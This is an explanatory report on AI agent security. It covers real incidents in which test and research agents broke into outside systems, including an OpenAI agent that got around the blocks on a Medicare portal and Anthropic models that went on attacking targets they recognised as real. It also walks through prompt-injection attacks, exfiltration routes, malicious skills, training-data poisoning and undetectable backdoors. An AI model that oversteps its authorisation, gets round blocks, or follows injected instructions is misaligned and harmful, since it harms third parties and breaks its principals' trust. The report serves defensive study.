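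Ordinary failures explain more of this case. The test machines had internet access they should not have had, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps it test models. The models did not need to escape, and they got into the real systems by exploiting basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had also told the models that everything was a simulation with no internet access, and their instructions for the exercise were to attack.

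The models' responses to evidence that their targets were real are less familiar. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In each run, the model recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. In its reasoning, it recognised that this would be an attack on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

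Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches their developers' intentions). Anthropic sells the models and so benefits from this conclusion, but it is fair for most of the conduct, since the models were following instructions based on false information. It fits the four Opus runs less well, because a human security tester who realised that the target was a stranger's company would be expected to stop and call the client, whatever the briefing said.

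### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI gave an internal agent a research task on medical spending, and nobody asked the agent to attack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

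The portal was an old system with a flaw that anyone could exploit without a password. The response was also slow in familiar ways. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers described the incident as low-impact.

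The incident is unusual because a routine question led to a break-in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and it had found a way around them. A human researcher in the same position would normally give up or write to the agency. The case is also difficult for threat modelling, because an organisation usually lists its own assets and asks who might attack them. To foresee this incident, OpenAI would have had to list other people's websites as things to protect and its own research agent as the threat.

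Software has unexpectedly harmed strangers before. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a student, spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. But the student had chosen how the worm would break in, whereas OpenAI's researchers had only asked a question about spending.

### What the existing definitions cover

The intrusions at Hugging Face, at the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure and at Medicare all involved access that the systems' owners had not authorised, and all exposed data. They would count as incidents under the definition that Anthropic's filing criticises, which does not depend on whether the intruder is a person or has a motive. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

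These cases are good evidence that developers should treat their own agents as possible intruders, but weaker evidence for the filing's argument, which concerns agents that stay within their permissions. The misread instruction, the calendar message and the inferred salaries still fall outside the definition unless the agent broke one of the organisation's policies.

One part of the Hugging Face affair does resemble the calendar message. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents could post on their message board with only the permissions they needed to install software, through a shared service not designed to keep users apart. OpenAI had not meant to let the agents communicate this way, but their permissions did not prevent it. A recognised category for such behaviour might have helped the team that saw an earlier version of the board in May to report it, though OpenAI could also have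 written its own reporting rule.

Australia may create a category of this kind. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the Medicare incident raised questions about whether anyone had broken the law, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce would also consider whether existing law suits AI. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says companies will have to report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification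 was then voluntary.

The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. If "misaligned behaviour" is defined broadly, a company might have to report an agent that inferred employees' salaries from documents it was allowed to read. A narrow definition could limit the reporting duty to break-ins, which the older definitions already cover.

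## Prompt injection: can instructions be separated from data?

The four views lead to different predictions about prompt injection. Suppose a repair firm's letter to the insurer contains a line telling the reader to email the customer's claim file to a stranger, and the staff's AI assistant obeys. If the inheritance view is right, this is a familiar flaw and an existing remedy should fix it. If the flaw comes from the way models learn, remedies from ordinary software should not remove it, and defences built into the model should keep failing, as most defences against adversarial examples did. Supporters of the extension view would expect adapted controls to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. People who include the agent in the threat model would care less about where the instruction came from, since a control that stops the email should work whether a letter or the agent's own mistake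 prompted it.

### How databases solved the problem

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the insurer's website looks up claims by surname. A programmer could write the lookup in either of these ways:

```
run("SELECT status FROM claims WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
run("SELECT status FROM claims WHERE surname = ?", surname)
```

The first line joins the customer's text to the command and sends the database a single string. This works for a customer named Smith, but when O'Brien fills in the form, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname, tries to parse the rest as part of the command, and returns an error. An attacker can deliberately type an apostrophe followed by SQL, such as a condition that is true of every row, and retrieve every customer's claims.

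The second line is a parameterised query. The database works out the structure of the command first, treating the question mark as a gap, and then receives the surname as a value for that gap. Nothing the customer types can change the structure, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what an attack might look like. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in a December 2025 post for the centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010. He says it is now rare in websites because a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

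Few old flaws have been fixed as completely as SQL injection. Operating systems, for example, can stop a computer from running an attacker's data as code by marking each region of memory as writable or executable but never both. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, points out that attackers learned to get round this by reusing code already in memory. SQL injection is therefore the most favourable comparison for supporters of the inheritance view.

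### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark. It receives the prompt, the clerk's request and the repair firm's letter as one sequence of tokens, the text fragments it processes. David C explains that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to treat everything between them as information. This resembles a parameterised query, but the database's code has no path by which a surname can become a command, whereas the model has only learned from examples that it should usually not obey marked text. The letter's wording still has to affect the probability of every token that follows, or the model couldn't answer questions about the letter.

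Complete separation might not even be desirable. If the letter says that the customer is deaf and prefers email, the assistant should take that into account. An agent using an unfamiliar online service may need to follow the steps in the service's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a rule against following any instruction found in data would be too restrictive for many tasks. Under a better rule, the agent would have to identify the new instructions and decide which to follow, whereas a database never has to make that decision about surnames.

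### How the NCSC's position hardened

David C had already raised the problem in August 2023, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. In his example, a bank's AI assistant reads a customer's transactions, follows instructions hidden in the reference field of one of them, and sends the customer's money to the attacker. He wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with language models, and that no surefire mitigations existed yet.

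By December 2025 his view had become firmer, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He also called the comparison between the two dangerous, because he had noticed that many web security specialists assumed they were conceptually similar. A team that makes this assumption may look for a product that stops prompt injection. He advised readers to beware of any product that claims to do so, and to be wary of filters that block known phrases.

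Others consider the flaw old. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an "age-old" problem in which systems fail to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that each generation of computing platforms has brought its own version of the problem. Desktop security treated programs as trusted and data as untrusted, for example, but phones had to run programs from unknown developers and so confined each one to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to everything else. They consider language-model agents perhaps the most severe case so far.

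The three sources differ mostly in what they call the flaw. All attribute it to mixing instructions with data, and none offers a way to stop a model from doing so.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. Hardy (1988) described the original confused deputy in a short article, *The Confused Deputy*, and called the story nearly true.

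About eleven years earlier, Hardy explains, the computer company Tymshare let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

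The fault appeared when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy found nothing wrong with the code as originally written. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

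Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

The insurer's staff assistant resembles the compiler because it acts with the clerk's authority while handling text from a repair firm that lacks that authority. Capabilities would help here too. For each job, the insurer could give the assistant a reference to one claim and one recipient, so that no letter could make it open other claims or write to anyone else. But the compiler's code determines how it uses each capability, whereas a model chooses how to use its capabilities, and the letter can influence that choice. An assistant that can read the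 whole claim file and write to the repair firm might still send the firm the customer's bank details.

This is why David C adds the word "inherently". He argues that a programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

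He likes a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would let an assistant that had read the repair firm's letter do only what the repair firm could do. It could no longer look up the claim, so the attack would fail, but the assistant would be little use to the clerk.

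### Tests of defences inside the model

Developers have tried to make models themselves resist injection. CAISI tested this resistance in January 2025 with AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, travel, messaging and banking settings. During these tasks, the agent comes across text meant to redirect it to a malicious task. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models.

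The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the workplace tasks, and tested them on the rest. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not designed them for.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these figures do not describe current products. But the gap between the figures follows the same pattern as the defences against adversarial examples that later attackers broke.

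In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

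The difference was large for two of the twelve defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These defences held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks to as low as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

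These results do not contradict David C's recommendation to mark untrusted text as a way to make injection harder, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model, whereas a dishonest repair firm may have neither. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

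Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. A single success is easy to achieve with so many attempts, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks worked on them. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, but not the reverse.

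Choosing a more resistant model would therefore help the insurer, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. But attackers succeeded at least once against every model in the contest.

### Why a low rate is not a boundary

Even if a developer reduced the success rate of malicious letters to 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

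Real attempts are not fully independent. CAISI took five malicious tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance, every task would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some attacks evidently fail almost every time, so repeating them helps the attacker less than if the attempts were independent. But an attacker can change the wording after each failure, or send the same letter to every company that uses the model.

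A trust boundary is useful because designers can rely on it. Developers of a banking app assume that the phone will keep other apps out of their app's files, and do not have to plan for that protection to fail one time in a hundred. A defence with a 1% failure rate is more like a spam filter. It stops most attacks, but the insurer still has to plan for the letters that get through, and 1% may be far too high if one of those letters can make the assistant email out a customer's medical records.

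### Treating the model as untrusted

Designers can instead assume that injection will sometimes work and limit what the model can do afterwards. In August 2023, Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, also for the NCSC, suggested placing a rules-based system over a model to block damaging actions even when somebody had prompted the model to take them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* develops this idea in detail. Operating systems already run programs without trusting them, and the paper argues that agents' designers should treat the model the same way.

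In their design, the model can only request actions. A reference monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model, checks each request against a written policy before the action is carried out. Security then depends on the monitor, the policy and the software they run on (together called the trusted computing base), not on whether the model follows instructions injected in the letter. Restricting the insurer's email tool to each customer's address on file is a small example.

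The researchers set out five principles and applied them to eleven published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft Copilot. The last column of the table shows the number of attacks in which they found a breach of each principle.

| Principle | What it requires | For the insurer's staff assistant | Attacks (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | It can open the claim in hand and no others | 6 |
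| Tamper resistance | Outsiders cannot alter the trusted parts | No letter can change the policy or the assistant's stored instructions | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, with no way round it | The monitor checks web requests as well as emails, since both can carry data out | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Private data does not reach untrusted places, even indirectly | Bank details never end up in a message to a repair firm | 11 |
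| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to approve or configure things wrongly | Clerks see few approval requests, in plain language | 2 |

In the ChatGPT case, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the Mac app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose URL contained the text. The app should not have let outside material write to trusted memory, and it should not have been able to contact any server at any time.

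Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted ping, a command for testing network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use ping to send out secret keys. The exemption was an ordinary mistake, and requiring approval for ping would have blocked that route.

These cases are persuasive, but the count in the table is weaker evidence than it seems. All eleven attacks broke the rule on information flow, as almost any data theft would, because it sends private information somewhere it should not go. As with STRIDE, classifying an attack afterwards does not show that a designer could have prevented it.

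The researchers accept that three large problems remain, the first of which is separating instructions from data. They suspect that persistent attackers will always be able to break that separation inside a model.

Another difficulty is writing the policy. A phone app does much the same job every day, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. If a clerk asks the assistant to send the repair firm what it needs for a quote, somebody has to turn that into a rule about which files the assistant may send and to which addresses. A second language model could write the rule, but it might misinterpret the request or be misled by the same letter, and the monitor would then enforce the wrong policy.

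The third is tracking information. Security engineers can attach labels to data, such as "private" or "from a stranger", that stay with it as it moves through the system. When a model combines several sources, nobody can yet reliably tell which of them influenced each part of the output, so the output has to receive every label. After the assistant has read the claim file and the letter, everything it writes is labelled both "private" and "from a stranger". A strict policy would then block every email to the repair firm, including the harmless ones, and attackers could try to exploit any exception.

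A less demanding approach starts from what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, recommends dividing work into stages so that no stage has all three. In the insurer's case, one session could read the letter and summarize it without access to claims or email. A clerk would check the summary and pass it to a second session that handles the claim. This takes some of the clerk's time, and the second session's safety depends on how well the clerk checks the summary.

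Critics also doubt that outside controls can contain a capable model, and point to OpenAI's agents, which escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to controls that did not fully mediate the agents' access to the internet. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the agents could still make outside requests through a shared service for installing software. This explanation is plausible, but one can explain almost any escape afterwards as a failure to apply some principle fully, and the researchers admit that these principles are difficult to apply across a large shared service.

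### Four agents under attack

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how far four existing agents follow such principles. They compare the model to a user who might fall for a phishing email, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has to protect the machine even if the user is fooled. All four agents are open-source personal assistants that run on the user's own computer: OpenClaw, the best known; IronClaw, which puts security first; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox.

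They tried 16 attacks on each agent, some through messages and others through malicious add-ons. Each agent ran in a fresh virtual machine with mostly recommended settings, while monitoring software in the operating system recorded what the agent actually did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Succeeded | Failed | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
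| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxing worked well in the agents that had it. Five of the attacks tried to reach protected parts of the system, such as stored passwords or the agent's own code. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none of them, while the other three agents together stopped 13 of 15 attempts.

The agents did much worse at separating one user from another. On all four agents, one user could extract data from another user's sessions, and an attacker could get the agent to send messages to people it should not have contacted. All four also put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. Pirch and colleagues think designers could give each tool a fresh input containing only what it needs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory, but they found no agent that did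 so.

Some of the failures had little to do with language models. OpenClaw's security check for add-ons missed a dangerous programming command if its parentheses were on a different line, a bug any programmer could fix. When Pirch and colleagues ran IronClaw with other models, most of the attacks still worked, although one failed with GPT-5.5 within their budget. This supports their claim that they were testing the design of the agents more than the resistance of one model.

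The test is good evidence that agents' makers have neglected established controls, and some evidence that those controls work when installed. It is weaker evidence about the hardest cases, because Pirch and colleagues used only direct attacks and did not try to combine them. They do not claim that an agent that stopped all 16 attacks would be secure.

### Fixing the plan before reading the letter

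*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, describes a more ambitious design called CaMeL. David C counts the paper among the first major publications on limiting injection through design. CaMeL uses two language models with an ordinary program between them. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to find the repair firm's latest letter and email the quoted price to the customer.

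1. The first model sees the clerk's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, extract the price, look up the customer's address and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program one step at a time.
3. To extract the price, the interpreter passes the letter to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The first model never sees that value.
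4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and keeps the labels attached as the program uses the values.
5. Before each call to a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the insurer's policy, which might say that an address for an email must come from the customer database or the clerk.

The second model may still follow instructions in the letter, but those instructions cannot add a step to the program or change where the email goes. The program is fixed before anything untrusted arrives, and the price is then inserted as a value, much as a surname is inserted into a parameterised query. The design keeps the model that plans the work away from the data, rather than relying on a model to separate instructions from data.

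The letter can still supply a false price. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that, even with separation, harmful data can do damage when the agent follows no instruction in it. The design also struggles when the plan depends on what a document says. For example, if the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the letter reasonably requests, the first model cannot write the program without knowing the requests. Someone at the insurer also still has to write the policy.

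Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do. The insurer could lose more or less than that, depending on how much of its clerks' work involves acting on other people's letters, which is probably a lot.

### Containing a flaw without removing it

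Supporters of the inheritance view can claim much of this as a success. Least privilege and reference monitors are decades old, and CaMeL applies the logic of the parameterised query. The NCSC has since issued interim advice on agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it covers human oversight, sandboxing, access controls, monitoring and a quick way to stop an agent. Organisations have also never found a way to stop staff from falling for phishing emails. They limit what each employee can do, and few people would say that gullible employees require a new kind of security.

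The comparison with staff is good but has limits. Employees fall for different tricks, and a suspicious one may warn the rest, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. CAISI also found families of attacks that often worked across different models. Wording that lets a fraudster trick the insurer's assistant may therefore also work at many other companies.

A bigger difference is that a website loses no functions when it switches to parameterised queries, whereas outside controls on a language model often take away something useful, such as access to claims, some of the tasks or a clerk's time. Old principles are therefore a full answer for some systems and only a partial one for others.

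Restricting the insurer's customer assistant to emailing the address on file has almost no drawback, so the insurer can treat the theft of claim files by email as an inherited threat with an inherited remedy. The staff assistant has to read letters from strangers, use private files and write to outsiders, often within a single task. The insurer can use the old principles to decide which of those abilities to remove, but they do not offer a way to keep all three safely. If the insurer needs all three and cannot accept the remaining risk, David C would advise leaving that work to the clerks.

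## Supply-chain risk: packages, model files and poisoned training data

The insurer downloaded most of what its assistant runs on from outside suppliers, including the language model, the program that runs it and many code libraries. An attacker who gets into any of those suppliers may get into the insurer too. Organisations have long managed this risk in ordinary software by recording where each component came from, checking digital signatures and scanning files for malware. If the inheritance view is right, a model is one more component and these checks should be enough. Supporters of the distinct-surface view would expect some models to pass every check and still help an attacker, because harmful behaviour can be part of the weights. Those who favour extension would keep the checks and add tests of how the model behaves. People who include the agent in the threat model would ask what the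 assistant could do if it behaved badly, whoever was to blame.

### A compromised package

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python code. LiteLLM is a Python library that passes requests to language models from different companies. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers had obtained an access token through a compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. The malware ran on installation, collected passwords and keys from the computer and sent them to the attackers. PyPI quarantined both versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then there had been more than 119,000 downloads.

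LiteLLM is an AI product, and the computers that run it often hold keys to AI services, but the attackers did not need to use or alter a model. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had already spread through JavaScript packages and a second security scanner. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the campaign reached telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service. PyPI describes a cycle in which the attackers use keys stolen from one project's developers to get into the next project, so a project's purpose hardly matters to them.

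The remedies are conventional too. A lock file lists the exact version of each package an application uses, along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not restricted to a particular version and fetched the newest one. Developers can also set their tools to ignore releases less than three days old, which would have protected them from the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, since PyPI quarantined each package within four hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities.

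These defences are still improving. In July, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison noted on his blog. PyPI had no evidence that anyone had poisoned an old, trusted release this way. For packages, then, AI systems inherit both the threat and the defences from ordinary IT.

### Model files that run code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into its weights and the code that uses them, and warns that attackers can tamper with either. Many developers have saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call functions, so opening the file can be harmful even though the weights themselves are only numbers.

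In a legitimate file, one of these functions might create an empty table for the weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command. The command runs as soon as the insurer's server opens the file, before anyone uses the model. Programmers call this unsafe deserialisation, and it affected ordinary web applications long before people shared language models. Python's documentation warns developers against opening pickle files from untrusted sources.

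A scanner can flag dangerous functions by reading the instructions without running them. Microsoft scans widely used models in its Foundry catalogue for malware of this kind. But an attacker can evade such a scanner by finding a harmful function that its makers overlooked.

Changing the file format is more dependable than scanning. A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, holds a short description of the tables followed by their numbers. The format cannot encode instructions to call a function, so there are none for a scanner to miss. Like a parameterised query, it removes the route that the attack needs, and the insurer loses nothing by using it.

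However, the safer format protects only the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which the user has to agree to run. The insurer should review that code as it would any other program from a stranger. Microsoft notes that attackers can also hide malware in a model's metadata.

### Tools and skills for agents

Agents introduce a kind of component, called a skill, in which the text matters as much as the code. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads for a particular kind of job. The security firm Koi found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, or about one in thirteen, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), a filing to CAISI from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The Koi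 post cited in the filing has a count of 341 in its title, so the higher number probably comes from a later update.

By their account, the skills secretly gave their creators access to everything the user's agent could reach. This is much like malware in a phone app or browser extension, and familiar remedies apply, such as reviewing skills before publication and limiting their permissions.

Anthropic also points out that a compromised tool can carry a prompt injection as well as run malicious code, because the text it returns goes straight into the model's input. Anthropic argues that traditional supply-chain frameworks do not account for this. The risk is greater with a skill, because the agent is supposed to follow its instructions.

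Suppose the insurer's staff install a skill for writing to repair firms, and one of its instructions is to attach the full claim file to every request for a quote. The skill contains no code, so a malware scan finds nothing. The instruction isn't suspicious in itself, because another company might have good reasons to send its contractors full files. To catch it, a reviewer has to know what the skill is for and what the insurer would consider acceptable. A second language model could help review the skill, but an attacker could write the skill to mislead that model too.

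The insurer can inspect a skill stored on its own computers and record its hash. A tool that runs on somebody else's server is harder to check, because its operator can change what it does after the insurer has approved it. Businesses already accept this risk with ordinary online services. A malicious currency service could send the insurer's payment program false exchange rates but could not make the program start emailing customers' files, whereas a malicious tool might get an agent to do so. Anthropic says the main defence at present is curation, meaning that somebody decides which tools to list.

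Anthropic also wrote that its list of threats to agents came from its own research and testing rather than from observed incidents. Koi had published its first findings about ClawHub five weeks earlier, so the ordinary-malware part of the threat was already real. There is less evidence for skills that do damage through their wording alone.

### Planting a backdoor in training data

To tamper with a package, an attacker usually has to steal a key or deceive a developer. Poisoning training data can be easier, because companies collect much of the text for language models from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor that a chosen trigger activates.

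Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments described below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.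 A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

They also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and trained each combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between at each step. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the attack had noticeably damaged the text.

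With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents it failed. The result with 250 held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. This is plausibly because clean text never contains the trigger, so only the poisoned documents teach the model what should follow that phrase, however much clean text there is.

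The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. So if the insurer trains its model on letters from customers and repair firms, it can't count on a large number of honest letters to offset a dishonest sender's.

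The study is less alarming for commercial chatbots than its headline number makes it seem. Gibberish is a nuisance but of little use to a criminal, and the researchers chose it because it was easy to measure during training. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current standards. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with up to 24 billion weights, in which planted triggers caused a harmless switch of language. It studied how the triggers work inside a model, not how few documents are needed to plant them.

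Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in a model's original training data would survive the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant. When they trained a model further on clean text, a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. But Microsoft notes that in earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, though Anthropic's researchers had not planted them in the original training data.

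A backdoor added by fine-tuning can do more damage than making a model output gibberish. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and ended with an extra tool call that sent out login credentials. The trained agent gave users the same reply whatever the date, but when the date was in 2026 it also made the extra call. An insurer that tested this agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong, and its customers would not have noticed the theft once it began.

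The insurer could still have caught it, because the tool call has to pass through ordinary code. A log would record the call, and an email tool that can write only to the customer's address on file would block a message to anyone else.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing for a backdoor may be hopeless in some cases. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under certain assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

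Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a private key can produce signatures that others can verify but not forge. The company takes an honest model *h* and delivers a different model *h′* instead:

*h′*(*x*) = the company's chosen answer, if *x* contains a valid hidden signature; otherwise *h*(*x*)

The bank can send *h′* as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one on which the two models differ. Cryptographers believe nobody can do that in a realistic amount of time. This guarantee covers a bank that can only query the model. A bank that can read the model's code or weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

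The second construction stays hidden even from a bank that has the weights and all the training data, but it applies only to simple networks. One such network computes many random weighted sums of the input and takes the cosine of each. Training adjusts only how the model combines the cosines, so the weights inside the sums keep their random starting values. The dishonest company uses the correct data and training method, but it draws those "random" weights in a way that conceals a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction adds about half a turn to the angle inside every cosine. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, this flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the model's score, and a rejection becomes an approval.

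The bank could tell these weights from truly random ones only by solving a problem about high-dimensional grids of points. Some modern encryption depends on that problem being hard. Nobody has proved that it is, but banks already rely heavily on assumptions of this kind.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is fair if the buyer can test the model only by querying it, but their proof for buyers who can examine the weights covers just two types of small network and does not directly apply to language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes later proofs that extend the result to image models and to a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

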